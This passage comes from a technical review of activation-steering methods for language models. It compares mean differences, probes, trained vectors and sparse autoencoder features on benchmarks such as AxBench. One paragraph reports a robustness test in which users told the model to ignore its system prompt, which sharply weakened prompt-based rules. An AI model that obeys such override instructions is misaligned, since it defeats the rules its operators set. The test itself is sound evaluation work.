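A classifier's gradients also did better than a mean difference in a test on image generation. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, steered a diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in many small steps. They wanted it to draw a kuvasz, a breed of large white dog, although it had no built-in way to request a particular class. They found the steering direction as follows:

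1. Add some noise to labelled images, about 1,300 of the target class and 8,900 others, and record the diffusion model's activations.
2. Train a predictor $f$ to tell the target class from the rest using these activations.
3. Compute the gradient of $f$ at each activation $h_i$, and combine the gradients in a matrix, $A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^\top$.
4. Use $A$ to change how the predictor measures the distance between activations, and train it again. Repeat this several times.
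5. Take the direction along which the final gradients are largest overall, with its sign chosen to point towards the target class.

The predictor is a Recursive Feature Machine, a method that learns which directions in its input matter for a prediction. The researchers compared its direction with the mean difference, which they computed by subtracting the average activation over all images from the average over images of kuvaszok. A separate image classifier recognised the right breed in 30.5% of the images steered with the predictor's direction and 6.2% of those steered with the mean difference. The predictor's direction also gave more varied poses, while the mean difference produced many similar dogs standing in profile.

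These are gradients of a predictor trained on activations, so the method is closer to a linear probe than to a local gradient direction or an optimised steering vector. Wang and colleagues make the connection explicit in a simplified case. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $S$, and $d$ is the difference between their averages, the direction is proportional to

$$(S+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}d,$$

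where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise relative to the signal. Without noise, this is $S^{-1}d$, the best linear classifier in the earlier discussion of filters. As the noise increases, $\sigma^2 I$ outweighs $S$, and the direction approaches the mean difference.

In this simplified case, the two directions use the same class averages but treat correlations differently. If the training photographs often show the breed standing in profile, the mean difference will include that pose. A predictor can give the pose less weight if the pose adds little information about the breed. That would explain the more varied images, but the researchers judged the poses by eye and didn't test this explanation.

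The comparison also covers only one class, the hardest of the four on which they tested their full method. Accuracy on the other three was between 83% and 98%, but there is no corresponding result for the mean difference. Many of the images counted as failures were near misses. The four most common labels for the images made with the predictor's direction were all large, light-coloured dogs, and together they covered 71% of the images. The experiment supports correcting a mean difference for correlations between activations but provides no evidence about gradients of the model's output.

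## Results across many concepts and behaviours

Each comparison so far covered one task or a few related ones, and the rankings conflict. A method may win on a single task because its data or settings happen to suit that task. Testing hundreds of concepts under one scoring rule reduces the effect of such luck, but it can't remove a bias that affects every concept in the same way.

### How AxBench scores steering

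The standard test of this kind is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared twelve ways of making a chat model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. It used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from automatically written labels for the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations.

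Each concept has 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o mini follows an instruction and works the concept into its response. In the other half, the Gemma model answers different instructions normally. The mean difference between the two halves therefore reflects the concept, but also any differences between the two models' writing and between the two sets of instructions.

To test a vector, the researchers add it at 14 different strengths while the model answers ten new instructions. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it follows the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

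$$S=\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves the concept out has ratings of 0, 2 and 2. An ordinary average would give it 1.33, but its AxBench score is 0. Gibberish about the Golden Gate Bridge also scores 0. The rule penalises damage only if the judge can see it in the answer, so a vector that ruined the model's arithmetic would lose nothing on a request for a recipe.

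The researchers use five of the ten instructions to choose the best steering strength for each method and concept, and compute the reported score from the other five. Prompting has no strength to tune. A language model writes a prompt about the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's instruction.

### Good detectors can steer badly

AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in a passage. A vector's detection score depends on how far the activations point along it. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Both columns are averages over the four combinations of model and layer, except that full finetuning covers only the smaller model.

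| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (low-rank finetuning of activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (low-rank finetuning of weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (rank-one finetuning) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
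| Optimised vector, trained at strength 1 | 0.912 | 0.026 |

ReFT-r1 is the rank-one finetuning that Goyal and Daumé used on needless refusals. It trains a single vector $w$ to detect and steer at once. Each token gets a detection score, $\max(0, h_j\cdot w)$, and the average of the $k$ highest scores sets the strength at which training adds $w$ to every token:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac1k\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}\max(0,\,h_j\cdot w)\Big)\,w.$$

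The loss is the cross-entropy of the response that contains the concept, plus a penalty on the detection scores outside the top $k$. At test time, the researchers add $w$ at a chosen strength, as they do with the other vectors.

The mean difference, the probe and ReFT-r1 are statistically tied for detection, but ReFT-r1 steers more than twice as well as the mean difference and five times as well as the probe. This fits Barez and colleagues' warning that a model may not use the information a probe finds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires an intervention and a measured change in behaviour for the strongest claims about a network's computation.

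The detection test is also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so many of the concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The results may therefore carry over poorly to traits such as honesty.

The study's most useful result on side effects comes from varying the steering strength. With every method, larger vectors made the model follow instructions less well, but at any given level of instruction following, steering with ReFT-r1 included the concept better than steering with any other vector. This comparison holds only one side effect constant, the loss of instruction following.

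In the last row of the table, a vector trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss steered far worse than the mean difference, so training on the output isn't enough to make a vector steer well.

### Newer scores

The poor result came largely from how the vector was trained, and later work greatly improved it using the same loss. In the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues sampled a different steering strength at each training step and searched for better training settings. The table gives AxBench scores for each model and layer. The two Gemma-3 columns cover only 100 concepts and allow longer answers, so they aren't comparable with the others.

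| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, strength 1 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | – | – |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |
| Cross-entropy, varied strength | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
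| RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

Gradient-trained vectors have both the highest and the lowest scores of any vectors in this table. BiPO, which beat the mean difference in its own paper, scores below it in three of the four settings here. The training loss and how a method handles steering strength therefore matter at least as much as whether it uses gradients.

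The comparison also favours the trained vectors somewhat. Wu and colleagues ran 72 training trials for each method on the smaller models to find good settings, but took the mean-difference scores from the original study. That study computed its mean differences from the unmatched examples described above. RePS used matched pairs of responses, which would also have allowed a cleaner mean difference.

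Prompting leads in five of the six columns, but its lead depends on cooperative users. When the researchers instead tested keeping a concept out of the answers, prompting scored 1.258 on Gemma-3-27B and the RePS vector scored 1.031. They then tested 20 rules with users who told the model to ignore its system prompt. Prompting fell to 0.275 at best, while the RePS vector, which users cannot directly access, scored 0.734.

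Vectors have since caught up with prompting on some models. Bao and colleagues learned the steering strength during training and applied the vector to only four tokens of the prompt. Their best version scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.803 vs. 0.698) and Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 vs. 1.060), but lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.905 vs. 1.075). *MetaSteer* (2026) also reports higher scores than prompting, but its intervention is nonlinear and depends on the context. Prompting is still the first comparison to make, as Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* (2025) advises.

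The newest result is from *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, November 2026), which trains one vector per layer and adds all of them to every token. On AxBench with Gemma-2-2B, these vectors scored 0.87 and the mean difference scored 0.21. Two research groups have thus found that well-trained vectors score several times as high as mean differences on this benchmark.

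A steered model can score high on AxBench and still lose most of its ability to do arithmetic, because the benchmark's harmonic mean doesn't measure that loss. Bao and colleagues gave steered models arithmetic problems and averaged the results over 50 concepts. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of the problems without steering, 93% with a steering prompt, and about 7% with trained vectors added to every token. Gemma-2-9B fell from 93% to 9% with a cross-entropy vector and to 4% with a preference-trained one. The researchers didn't test mean differences, which might do as much harm if they were strong enough to express the concept equally well.

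### Averages over unlike behaviours

Gröger and colleagues also compared their trained vectors with three kinds of extracted vector on nine behaviours and 18 models. The extracted vectors were the mean activation difference, the main direction of variation among the same differences, and a vector taken from prompts with examples. The researchers tried each at the best single layer and at all layers, and counted only the variant that did best on the test instructions, which favoured extraction. The trained vectors still averaged 0.68, compared with 0.17 for the best extracted vector.

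The average combines very different tasks. Three of the behaviours are rules, such as copying the input, and two are arbitrary codes that the model has to learn from the training data. Extracted vectors are not an obvious tool for either. The other four are closer to what people usually steer:

| Behaviour | Trained vectors | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
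| Answer in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Talk like a pirate | 0.29 | −0.05 |
| Be a grumpy critic | 0.19 | at or below 0 |

A score of 0 means no change from the unsteered model. The extracted vectors average 0.20 over these four behaviours, and this comes entirely from bullet points. The average alone doesn't show that someone who wanted bullet points could use a mean difference and skip the training.

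### How often mean differences push the wrong way

An average for one behaviour can also hide differences between prompts. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that adding a mean difference often moves the answers to some prompts away from the target, and that how often this happens depends mainly on the behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chat model's personality and attitudes. For each set, they computed a mean difference from 250 questions, added it to Llama-2-7B's activations, and measured on 500 other questions whether the target answer's score rose relative to the alternative's.

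They repeated this with seven ways of writing the training prompts, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a ready-made answer. All seven raised the target score on average, but the score fell on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the prompt format. For individual behaviours this share ranged from 3% to 50%, and at 50% the vector is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. The measure counts any drop in the relative score, even one that doesn't change the answer.

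More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. With 200 or more training questions, vectors built from different random samples had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Using a different prompt format changed the direction far more, with similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but hardly affected how well the vectors worked.

The better guide to success, as noted earlier, was agreement among the individual activation differences. To see why, scale each difference $d_i$ to length 1 and let $m$ be their average. The average cosine similarity between the differences and $m$ is

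$$\frac1N\sum_i \frac{d_i\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert}=\frac{m\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert}=\lVert m\rVert.$$

For a large dataset, $\lVert m\rVert^2$ is close to the average cosine similarity between pairs of differences. If that average is 0.25, a typical difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the steering vector. If it is near zero, the vector is similar to almost none of the differences used to compute it. For behaviours whose differences agreed more, steering had larger effects and shifted the model the wrong way on fewer questions.

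Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a fixed shift is too simple for some behaviours. If so, optimised vectors should have the same problem. Neither the thesis nor the paper by Braun and colleagues tested this, because both used only mean differences, in one model and at one layer. Braun and colleagues expect their results to extend to BiPO but leave testing this to others.

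### Concepts whose direction changes with the context

Activation differences for the same concept can point in different directions because the training prompts are poor, or because the model represents the concept differently in different contexts. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, separated these two causes. They studied 20 concepts, including humour, sycophancy and a fixation on the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer.

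Let $\gamma$ be the average cosine similarity between differences that share a question, and $A$ the average over all pairs. Their measure of context dependence, which they call granularity, is

$$\mathcal{G}=\frac{\gamma}{A}.$$

Suppose the five instruction pairs agree well on each question, with $\gamma=0.6$, but the direction they share changes from one question to the next, so that $A=0.3$. Granularity is then 2. Better instructions can't fix this disagreement between questions. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction and the instruction pair for only 16%. The remaining 42% was specific to combinations of the two.

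If the direction that produces the behaviour turns in this way, no single vector can work well everywhere. Let $u_q$ be the best direction of length 1 for question $q$, and let $\bar u$ be the average of these directions. For any steering vector $v$ of length 1, the average match over $n$ questions is

$$\frac1n\sum_q u_q\cdot v=\bar u\cdot v\le\lVert\bar u\rVert.$$

If the best directions for two questions are 120 degrees apart, the best compromise lies halfway between them and has a match of 0.5 with each. Turning it towards one direction makes it worse for the other question. If the two directions are opposite, any vector that helps on one question hurts on the other. This limit applies to every method of computing $v$. Gradient descent may find a better compromise than averaging, but a method that needs different directions for different questions has to choose the vector after the question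 is known.

Robertson and colleagues measured how activation differences turn, which isn't quite the same as how the most effective steering directions turn. There is moderate evidence that this turning limits steering. Granularity correlated at −0.46 with the best steering score found for a concept, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. It was never very high on Gemma-3-27B, ranging from 0.73 for hallucination to 1.18 for a habit of citing books and news articles. The researchers think that a useful vector usually exists but can take a long search to find, because the best layer and strength differ between concepts. Concepts with high granularity took longer to tune, and steering them still worked less well than prompting even after a long search.

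A fixed trained vector can bring out something that a model already represents, but it couldn't supply a calculation that Gröger and colleagues tested. They asked models to count the vowels in a list of made-up words and give the remainder after dividing the count by three, a task where guessing is right a third of the time. Fixed vectors reached 37% accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B and 36% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, while LoRA, whose effect can vary with the input, reached 55% and 52%. A linear classifier couldn't read the answer from the unsteered model's activations either.

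### Judges and strengths

All the open-ended scores in this section depend on automated judges, which can give the same text very different scores. Robertson and colleagues had three models rate 88,000 answers for how strongly they expressed a concept. The average was 59 out of 100 with Gemma-3-12B as the judge, 48 with GPT-4.1 mini and 40 with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The judges' scores largely agreed on which settings steered more strongly, with correlations of at least 0.82 between any two judges. But the same layer and strength scored best with all three judges for only 9 of the 20 concepts. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies that use different judges.

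The choice of judge may also favour some methods. In the experiments by Bao and colleagues, GPT-4o mini both wrote the training responses and graded the results. A vector trained to reproduce those responses may score higher because the steered text resembles the judge's own writing.

The two studies also combine ratings differently. Robertson and colleagues take the ordinary average of the concept and coherence ratings, so a perfectly coherent answer that ignores the concept scores 50 out of 100, when it would score 0 on AxBench. A vector too weak to have any effect therefore scores much higher in their study than on AxBench.

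Studies also differ in how they choose the steering strength. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a reply to AxBench's results on sparse autoencoders, uses whichever of 20 strengths the judge rates highest for each feature. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports the best of six strengths for most of its methods. If the same answers are used to choose the strength and to compute the score, random variation inflates the score for steering but not for prompting. AxBench avoids this problem by using separate instructions for the two steps, although it uses only five instructions to choose among 14 strengths.

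Testing too few strengths can hide a good vector. Gröger and colleagues' trained vectors typically kept 90% of their benefit only when scaled to between 0.80 and 1.34 times their trained length. If extracted vectors have an equally narrow range, the five strengths tried for them may have missed it. Testing at only one layer can also hide a good vector. On both Gemma-2 models, the mean difference scored far higher on AxBench at the earlier layer than at the later one.

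AxBench's usual score also sets no minimum for quality. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) added one by keeping only the concepts for which every method reached a given rating for fluency and instruction following on all three models tested. The ranking of methods didn't change as the threshold rose, but the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most. No concepts remained above a threshold of 1.7 out of 2, so AxBench provides no ranking for users who need answers almost as good as the unsteered model's.

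## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

Nobody knows which direction in an ordinary chat model represents a concept, so researchers judge a steering vector by the text the model produces with it, and a judge can miss other changes. Some experiments avoid this problem by using setups in which the right answer is known in advance. Researchers plant a known flaw in the data, train a small model on a game whose moves can be checked, generate sentences from a grammar, or steer a model that outputs a physical quantity.

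*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes research on why and when steering fails from research on how often it fails in practice, and places its own work with artificial sentences in the first group. A single counterexample in a tiny model can refute a general rule, such as the rule that a direction which predicts a property can also control it, but it can't show how often the rule fails in a model with billions of parameters. A ranking of methods on artificial data also may not hold for ordinary text.

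### A topic planted in the contrast data

In theory, a mean difference includes whatever usually accompanies the target concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests this by deliberately pairing the target with an unwanted topic. The researchers took ten AxBench concepts and sorted the instructions into five topics according to their activations. They then built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Because they knew that topic's direction, they could measure how much of it entered each steering vector.

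The plain vector in this test is the average activation for the target concept minus the mean of all the concepts' averages. With the skewed data, its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849, so the topic direction accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length. Its AxBench score fell from 0.565 with balanced data to 0.306. When the researchers projected the known topic direction out of the vector, the score rose to 0.583, which suggests that the topic caused the whole loss.

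Outside such a test, a researcher usually doesn't know the direction of the nuisance. The paper's own method, covariance filtering, estimates what to remove from the other concepts in the dataset:

1. Subtract the mean of the concepts' averages from every activation.
2. For each concept $c$, compute the matrix $S_c$, the average of $\tilde h\tilde h^\top$ over its shifted activations $\tilde h$. This records how far the activations spread in each direction.
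3. Subtract the other concepts' average matrix $\bar S$ from the target's, with a weight $r$:
$$A = S_{\text{target}} - r\,\bar S.$$
4. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $A$ with the largest eigenvalues, and project the mean difference onto the space they span.

The projection keeps directions in which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. It requires one matrix decomposition and no gradients.

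For example, let the first number in an activation represent the concept and the second the topic, and let the mean difference be $(1,2)$. Suppose that

$$S_{\text{target}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $r=1$, the leading eigenvector of $A$ points along $(2,1)$, and projecting the mean difference onto it gives $(1.6, 0.8)$. The topic component was twice as large as the concept component before the projection and is half as large after it. With $r=2$, it would be about a fifth as large.

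In the planted-topic test, the filtered vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.071 with the topic direction. It scored 0.543, which is 88% of its score with balanced data, although the method had no access to the topic labels.

Filtering also helped in tests without a planted nuisance. On three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, it raised the AxBench score of an ordinary two-group mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36. For the concept of date-related programming, the researchers converted the Qwen3-8B vectors directly into token scores. The plain mean difference ranked words such as "negotiations" and "conditions" highest, while the complete method ranked fragments of date-handling code highest.

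The complete method also reduced fluency less in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that a judge rated at least somewhat fluent fell from 65% to 13% with the plain mean difference and from 98% to 83% with the filtered vector. The researchers had tuned both methods on the first turn.

These tests show that some of the damage from mean differences comes from unbalanced data, and that a researcher can remove that damage without gradients. They don't show whether gradients would have done better, because none of them included a vector derived from the model's output. The filter can also only detect a nuisance that varies among the other concepts' examples. If one author wrote all the examples of the target concept and the other examples don't vary in that author's style, the filter will treat the style as part of the concept.

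### Correctness in an arithmetic game

Removing nuisances helps only if the remaining direction controls the behaviour. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this for correct reasoning using ChainSearch, a game based on the numbers round of the television show *Countdown*, in which a player combines six numbers to reach a target.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. A player might multiply 6 by 75 to get 450, then give up and go back to the start. The player might then multiply 10 by 50 to get 500 and subtract 75 to get 425. ChainSearch writes out each move, including every return to an earlier position, and ends with the complete expression.

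The researchers trained a transformer with 3 million parameters from scratch to write these searches. It answered 71% of test problems correctly. Because a program can check the game, the researchers could label each step by whether the target was still reachable and each search by whether its final answer was correct.

Early in the search, linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct well above chance, and by the end they reached an AUROC of about 0.94. By then the written search often shows whether the model has hit its target, which makes the high AUROC less surprising.

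Nwadike and colleagues then built three kinds of vector: the weights of a probe, the mean difference between correct and incorrect searches, and a vector optimised to make a correct final expression more likely. They scaled each to length 1 and added it to the outputs of attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. The mean difference and the optimised vector each fixed at most 5 of 256 new problems in any reported setting. In those settings, the mean difference broke 4 others and the optimised vector broke 3. When added to all 22 heads used, the probe's vector fixed 3 problems and broke 7.

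These numbers don't show that one method is better than another. Even a split of 7 to 3 could be chance, since ten flips of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about a third of the time. The optimised vector's net gain of two problems is less than one percentage point.

The optimised vector probably failed because its training task differed from the test. Training minimised the cross-entropy of a correct final expression that followed a fixed search, which the model had written without steering. Suppose the model had multiplied 6 by 75 and answered $6\times75-10$, which is 440. Training kept this failed search and adjusted the vector to make the correct expression, $10\times50-75$, more likely after it. Because the search was fixed, training could not favour a vector that improved it.

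A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a different answer. If the probability of the correct expression rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its log probability rises by 6.9, but the model will still almost always write something else. And when the original search succeeded, the target was the model's own answer, so training the vector only made the model more confident in it.

In the test, the steered model wrote a new search, and any token that the vector changed could affect all the moves that followed. To train for this, the researchers would have had to score newly generated searches, which is harder because backpropagation can't pass through the choice of a token. The same obstacle ruled out training vectors in the last of the model's four layers. A vector added there can change the outcome by changing the next token, but no later attention layer carries its effect to the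 answer tokens, so the gradient of the loss is exactly zero.

A fixed vector may also be unsuited to this task. A good move is $10\times50$ in one problem and $9\times12$ in another, so a single vector can help with both only if the model has some general setting for searching well. Larger reasoning models may have such a setting, and other researchers have raised their accuracy by steering behaviors such as reflection. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that correctness in their model has a nonlinear structure.

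The vectors changed the length of the searches and how often the model backtracked, but without a consistent benefit. Steering at more points in the search changed more outcomes, mostly for the worse. The optimised vector also broke more answers than it fixed when the researchers used it at its original length instead of length 1. A better setting may exist, since they compared steering strengths on only 16 validation problems per setting. Still, the experiment shows that a direction can predict success without being useful for steering, and that training a vector to make correct answers more likely doesn't guarantee that it will produce them.

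### Features that detect and features that control

The gap between prediction and control also matters when researchers choose a direction from an existing list, such as the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of the dictionary's directions, called features. Researchers usually find a feature for a concept by looking at the text that activates each feature.

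Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often selects the wrong feature. They distinguish input features, which detect a pattern in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. To tell them apart, they first convert a feature's direction into token scores and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature most strongly that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the highest-ranked token $t$ from the list. They then compute

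$$P=\Big(1-\frac{\text{rank of }t}{\text{vocabulary size}}\Big)\,p(t)$$

with and without the amplification, and take the difference. This measures the effect of an actual intervention, whereas a gradient would only estimate it.

Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In two Gemma-2 models, features with high input scores were mostly in the first half of the layers, and features with high output scores were mostly in the last third. One early feature responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A later feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

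On AxBench, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to AxBench's published scores of 0.191 and 0.140, which their own rerun exceeded without filtering. The filter drops every concept whose feature fails the threshold, so the higher averages cover fewer concepts.

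Other papers also find that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing features only by their statistical association with a behaviour is suboptimal for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gets better steering from choosing features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token than from choosing them by the output score.

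These studies measure whether a feature produces its intended effect. Mueller and colleagues also measured what else it changes. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences with known labels for four properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment, and domain (such as news or science). They could control how often any two properties occurred together. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

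For each label, such as "science", they found the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly and set that feature to five times its highest normal value. A probe on the model's last layer measured how far the log-odds of every label moved. They defined a feature's selectivity as

$$\frac{|\text{change in the target label}|}{\text{sum of }|\text{changes}|\text{ in the labels of the other three properties}}.$$

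Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how often the properties occurred together, although standard correlation-based tests had suggested that most features represented only one property. The denominator of the selectivity ratio adds up seven to nine labels, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that a typical unrelated label moved about half as far as the target.

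Each feature that Mueller and colleagues steered changed several properties on its own. When they steered two features at once, the effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, so interactions between features weren't the cause.

They then chose features by gradient attribution instead. For each feature, they backpropagated from the last-layer probe's score for the target label to the feature's activity $f_i$, and multiplied the gradient by that activity:

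$$\text{attribution}_i=\frac{\partial\,(\text{probe score})}{\partial f_i}\,f_i.$$

This estimates how much the score would fall if the feature were zero. The researchers averaged the estimate over many sentences and steered the feature with the highest average.

At similar steering strengths, the features chosen by gradient generally had much larger effects than those chosen by correlation, but were slightly less selective. Mueller and colleagues say this is likely because attribution gives high scores to features with a large effect on the target and doesn't lower the scores for effects on anything else.

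The larger effects may partly reflect how the researchers measured them. They chose the features using probes on the last layer and then tested them with similar probes on the same layer, so the method partly selected features that would do well on the test. The gradient also came from a probe rather than from the model's choice of words.

### Moving one peak in a particle spectrum

If gradient attribution is unselective because it ignores other effects, an obvious remedy is to include the gradients of those effects too. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, did this in ShellFlow, a model with about 3 million parameters that generates particle collisions. The model learned from real Large Hadron Collider data that had no labels showing which particles had produced the muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron.

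When a short-lived particle decays into two muons, physicists can calculate its mass from the muons' energies and directions. A histogram of these masses has narrow peaks at about 3.1, 9.5 and 91 GeV, which correspond to particles called the J/ψ, the Υ and the Z boson. The researchers wanted to move the Z peak and leave the rest of the spectrum unchanged. They could measure both the intended change and the side effects without a judge.

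For one million generated pairs of muons, they computed the gradient of the logarithm of the pair's mass with respect to the muons' activations. They scaled each gradient to length 1, giving $\hat g_p$ for pair $p$, and averaged the products within each group:

$$\Sigma_Z=\frac1n\sum_{p\,\in\,Z}\hat g_p\,\hat g_p^\top.$$

The quantity $v^\top\Sigma_Z v$ is then the average squared response of the Z pairs to a steering vector $v$. With $\Sigma_{\text{rest}}$ as the sum of the corresponding matrices for the other three groups (the J/ψ, the Υ and everything else), the researchers chose the $v$ that maximises

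$$\frac{v^\top\Sigma_Z v}{v^\top(\Sigma_Z+\Sigma_{\text{rest}})\,v}.$$

This resembles the earlier search for the direction with the smallest penalty, with the gradients of the other pairs determining the penalty for disturbing them. ShellFlow builds a collision in 200 steps, and the researchers computed a separate vector for each step.

Squaring the responses prevents opposite side effects from cancelling. Suppose every Z pair has the gradient $(1,1)$, while half of the other pairs have $(0,1)$ and the rest have $(0,-1)$. The average gradient of the other pairs is zero, so subtracting it from the Z average leaves $(1,1)$. Adding this vector raises the score by 1 for half of the other pairs and lowers it by 1 for the rest. The squared criterion instead gives $(1,0)$, which affects only the Z pairs.

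The vector moved the Z peak from about 91 GeV to roughly 80 or 102 GeV at strengths of −1 and +1. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues measured locality by the average change in the number of pairs in each histogram bin below 60 GeV:

| Steering strength | Average change per bin below 60 GeV |
|---|---|
| Between −1 and +1 | under 4% |
| +2 | 7.1% |
| −2 | 11.2% |

Sampling variation alone gave differences of about 2% to 3%, so the shift was very local at low strength. A random vector of the same length left the Z peak between 89 and 92 GeV and disturbed the rest of the spectrum more.

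The peak also became broader as it moved, because pairs within it responded by different amounts. This side effect falls inside the target region, so the measure of locality doesn't include it.

The gradients predicted that, to first order, the logarithm of the Z mass would change by 0.122 per unit of strength, and the fitted value was 0.126. Projecting out the direction while keeping its average value made the Z peak about 18% broader and left the spectrum below 60 GeV unchanged within the noise. Projecting out random directions broadened the peak by only 1% to 4%. This is evidence that the model uses the direction when it generates Z bosons.

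The researchers also compared three ways of combining the same gradients into a steering vector. They set the strengths so that each vector moved the Z peak equally far, which makes the comparison of side effects unusually fair. The figures below are for the largest downward shift.

| Combination of gradients | Average change per bin below 60 GeV |
|---|---|
| Ratio of squared responses | 11.2% |
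| Difference between average gradients | 36.3% |
| Difference between average gradients, corrected for spread (Fisher criterion) | 71.8% |

The Fisher criterion favours directions in which the pairs within each group respond alike, but it allows all the pairs outside the peak to shift together. A gradient-derived direction can therefore be precise or very disruptive, depending on how a researcher combines the gradients.

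This experiment provides much less evidence about mean differences. The researchers first tried a linear probe and a mean difference between activations, but report only that these vectors changed the spectrum in ways with no physical interpretation, and give no figures. They also tested these vectors for a different effect, changing the number of events in a peak rather than moving the peak.

The side effects also depended on the layer. The target responded most strongly to changes in the first of the model's six blocks, where the gradients were largest, but steering there distorted the J/ψ and Υ peaks, so the researchers used the second block.

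Steering had larger side effects in one of two other networks. In ShellFlow-B, an earlier version of the model, steering at strengths up to 1 changed the output by less than 8% per bin below 60 GeV. In ShellGATr, which is similar in size but has a different architecture, the output below 60 GeV changed three times as much for the same downward shift of the Z peak. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues don't know why, as ShellGATr's gradients had separated the Z pairs from the others just as well.

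## Audits of what a successful direction changes

Language models offer no direct check that a steering vector has changed the right thing, whereas physicists can see in a histogram whether a vector has moved the right peak. A vector meant to change a model's judgement may raise its score on a multiple-choice test only because it makes the letter C more likely. Several research groups have therefore tested other explanations for why vectors raise the target score.

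### When the answer letters change their meaning

In August 2026, Gao and colleagues published an audit based on NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. On a boat, for example, people expect the chef to cook, but cooking is taboo for the engineer. Each prompt describes a situation and lists three options: A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. To build a direction meant to shift answers from taboo to expected, the researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in a detail such as the person's role. They then subtracted the average activation on the taboo versions from the average on the expected versions. They recorded the activations just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the model.

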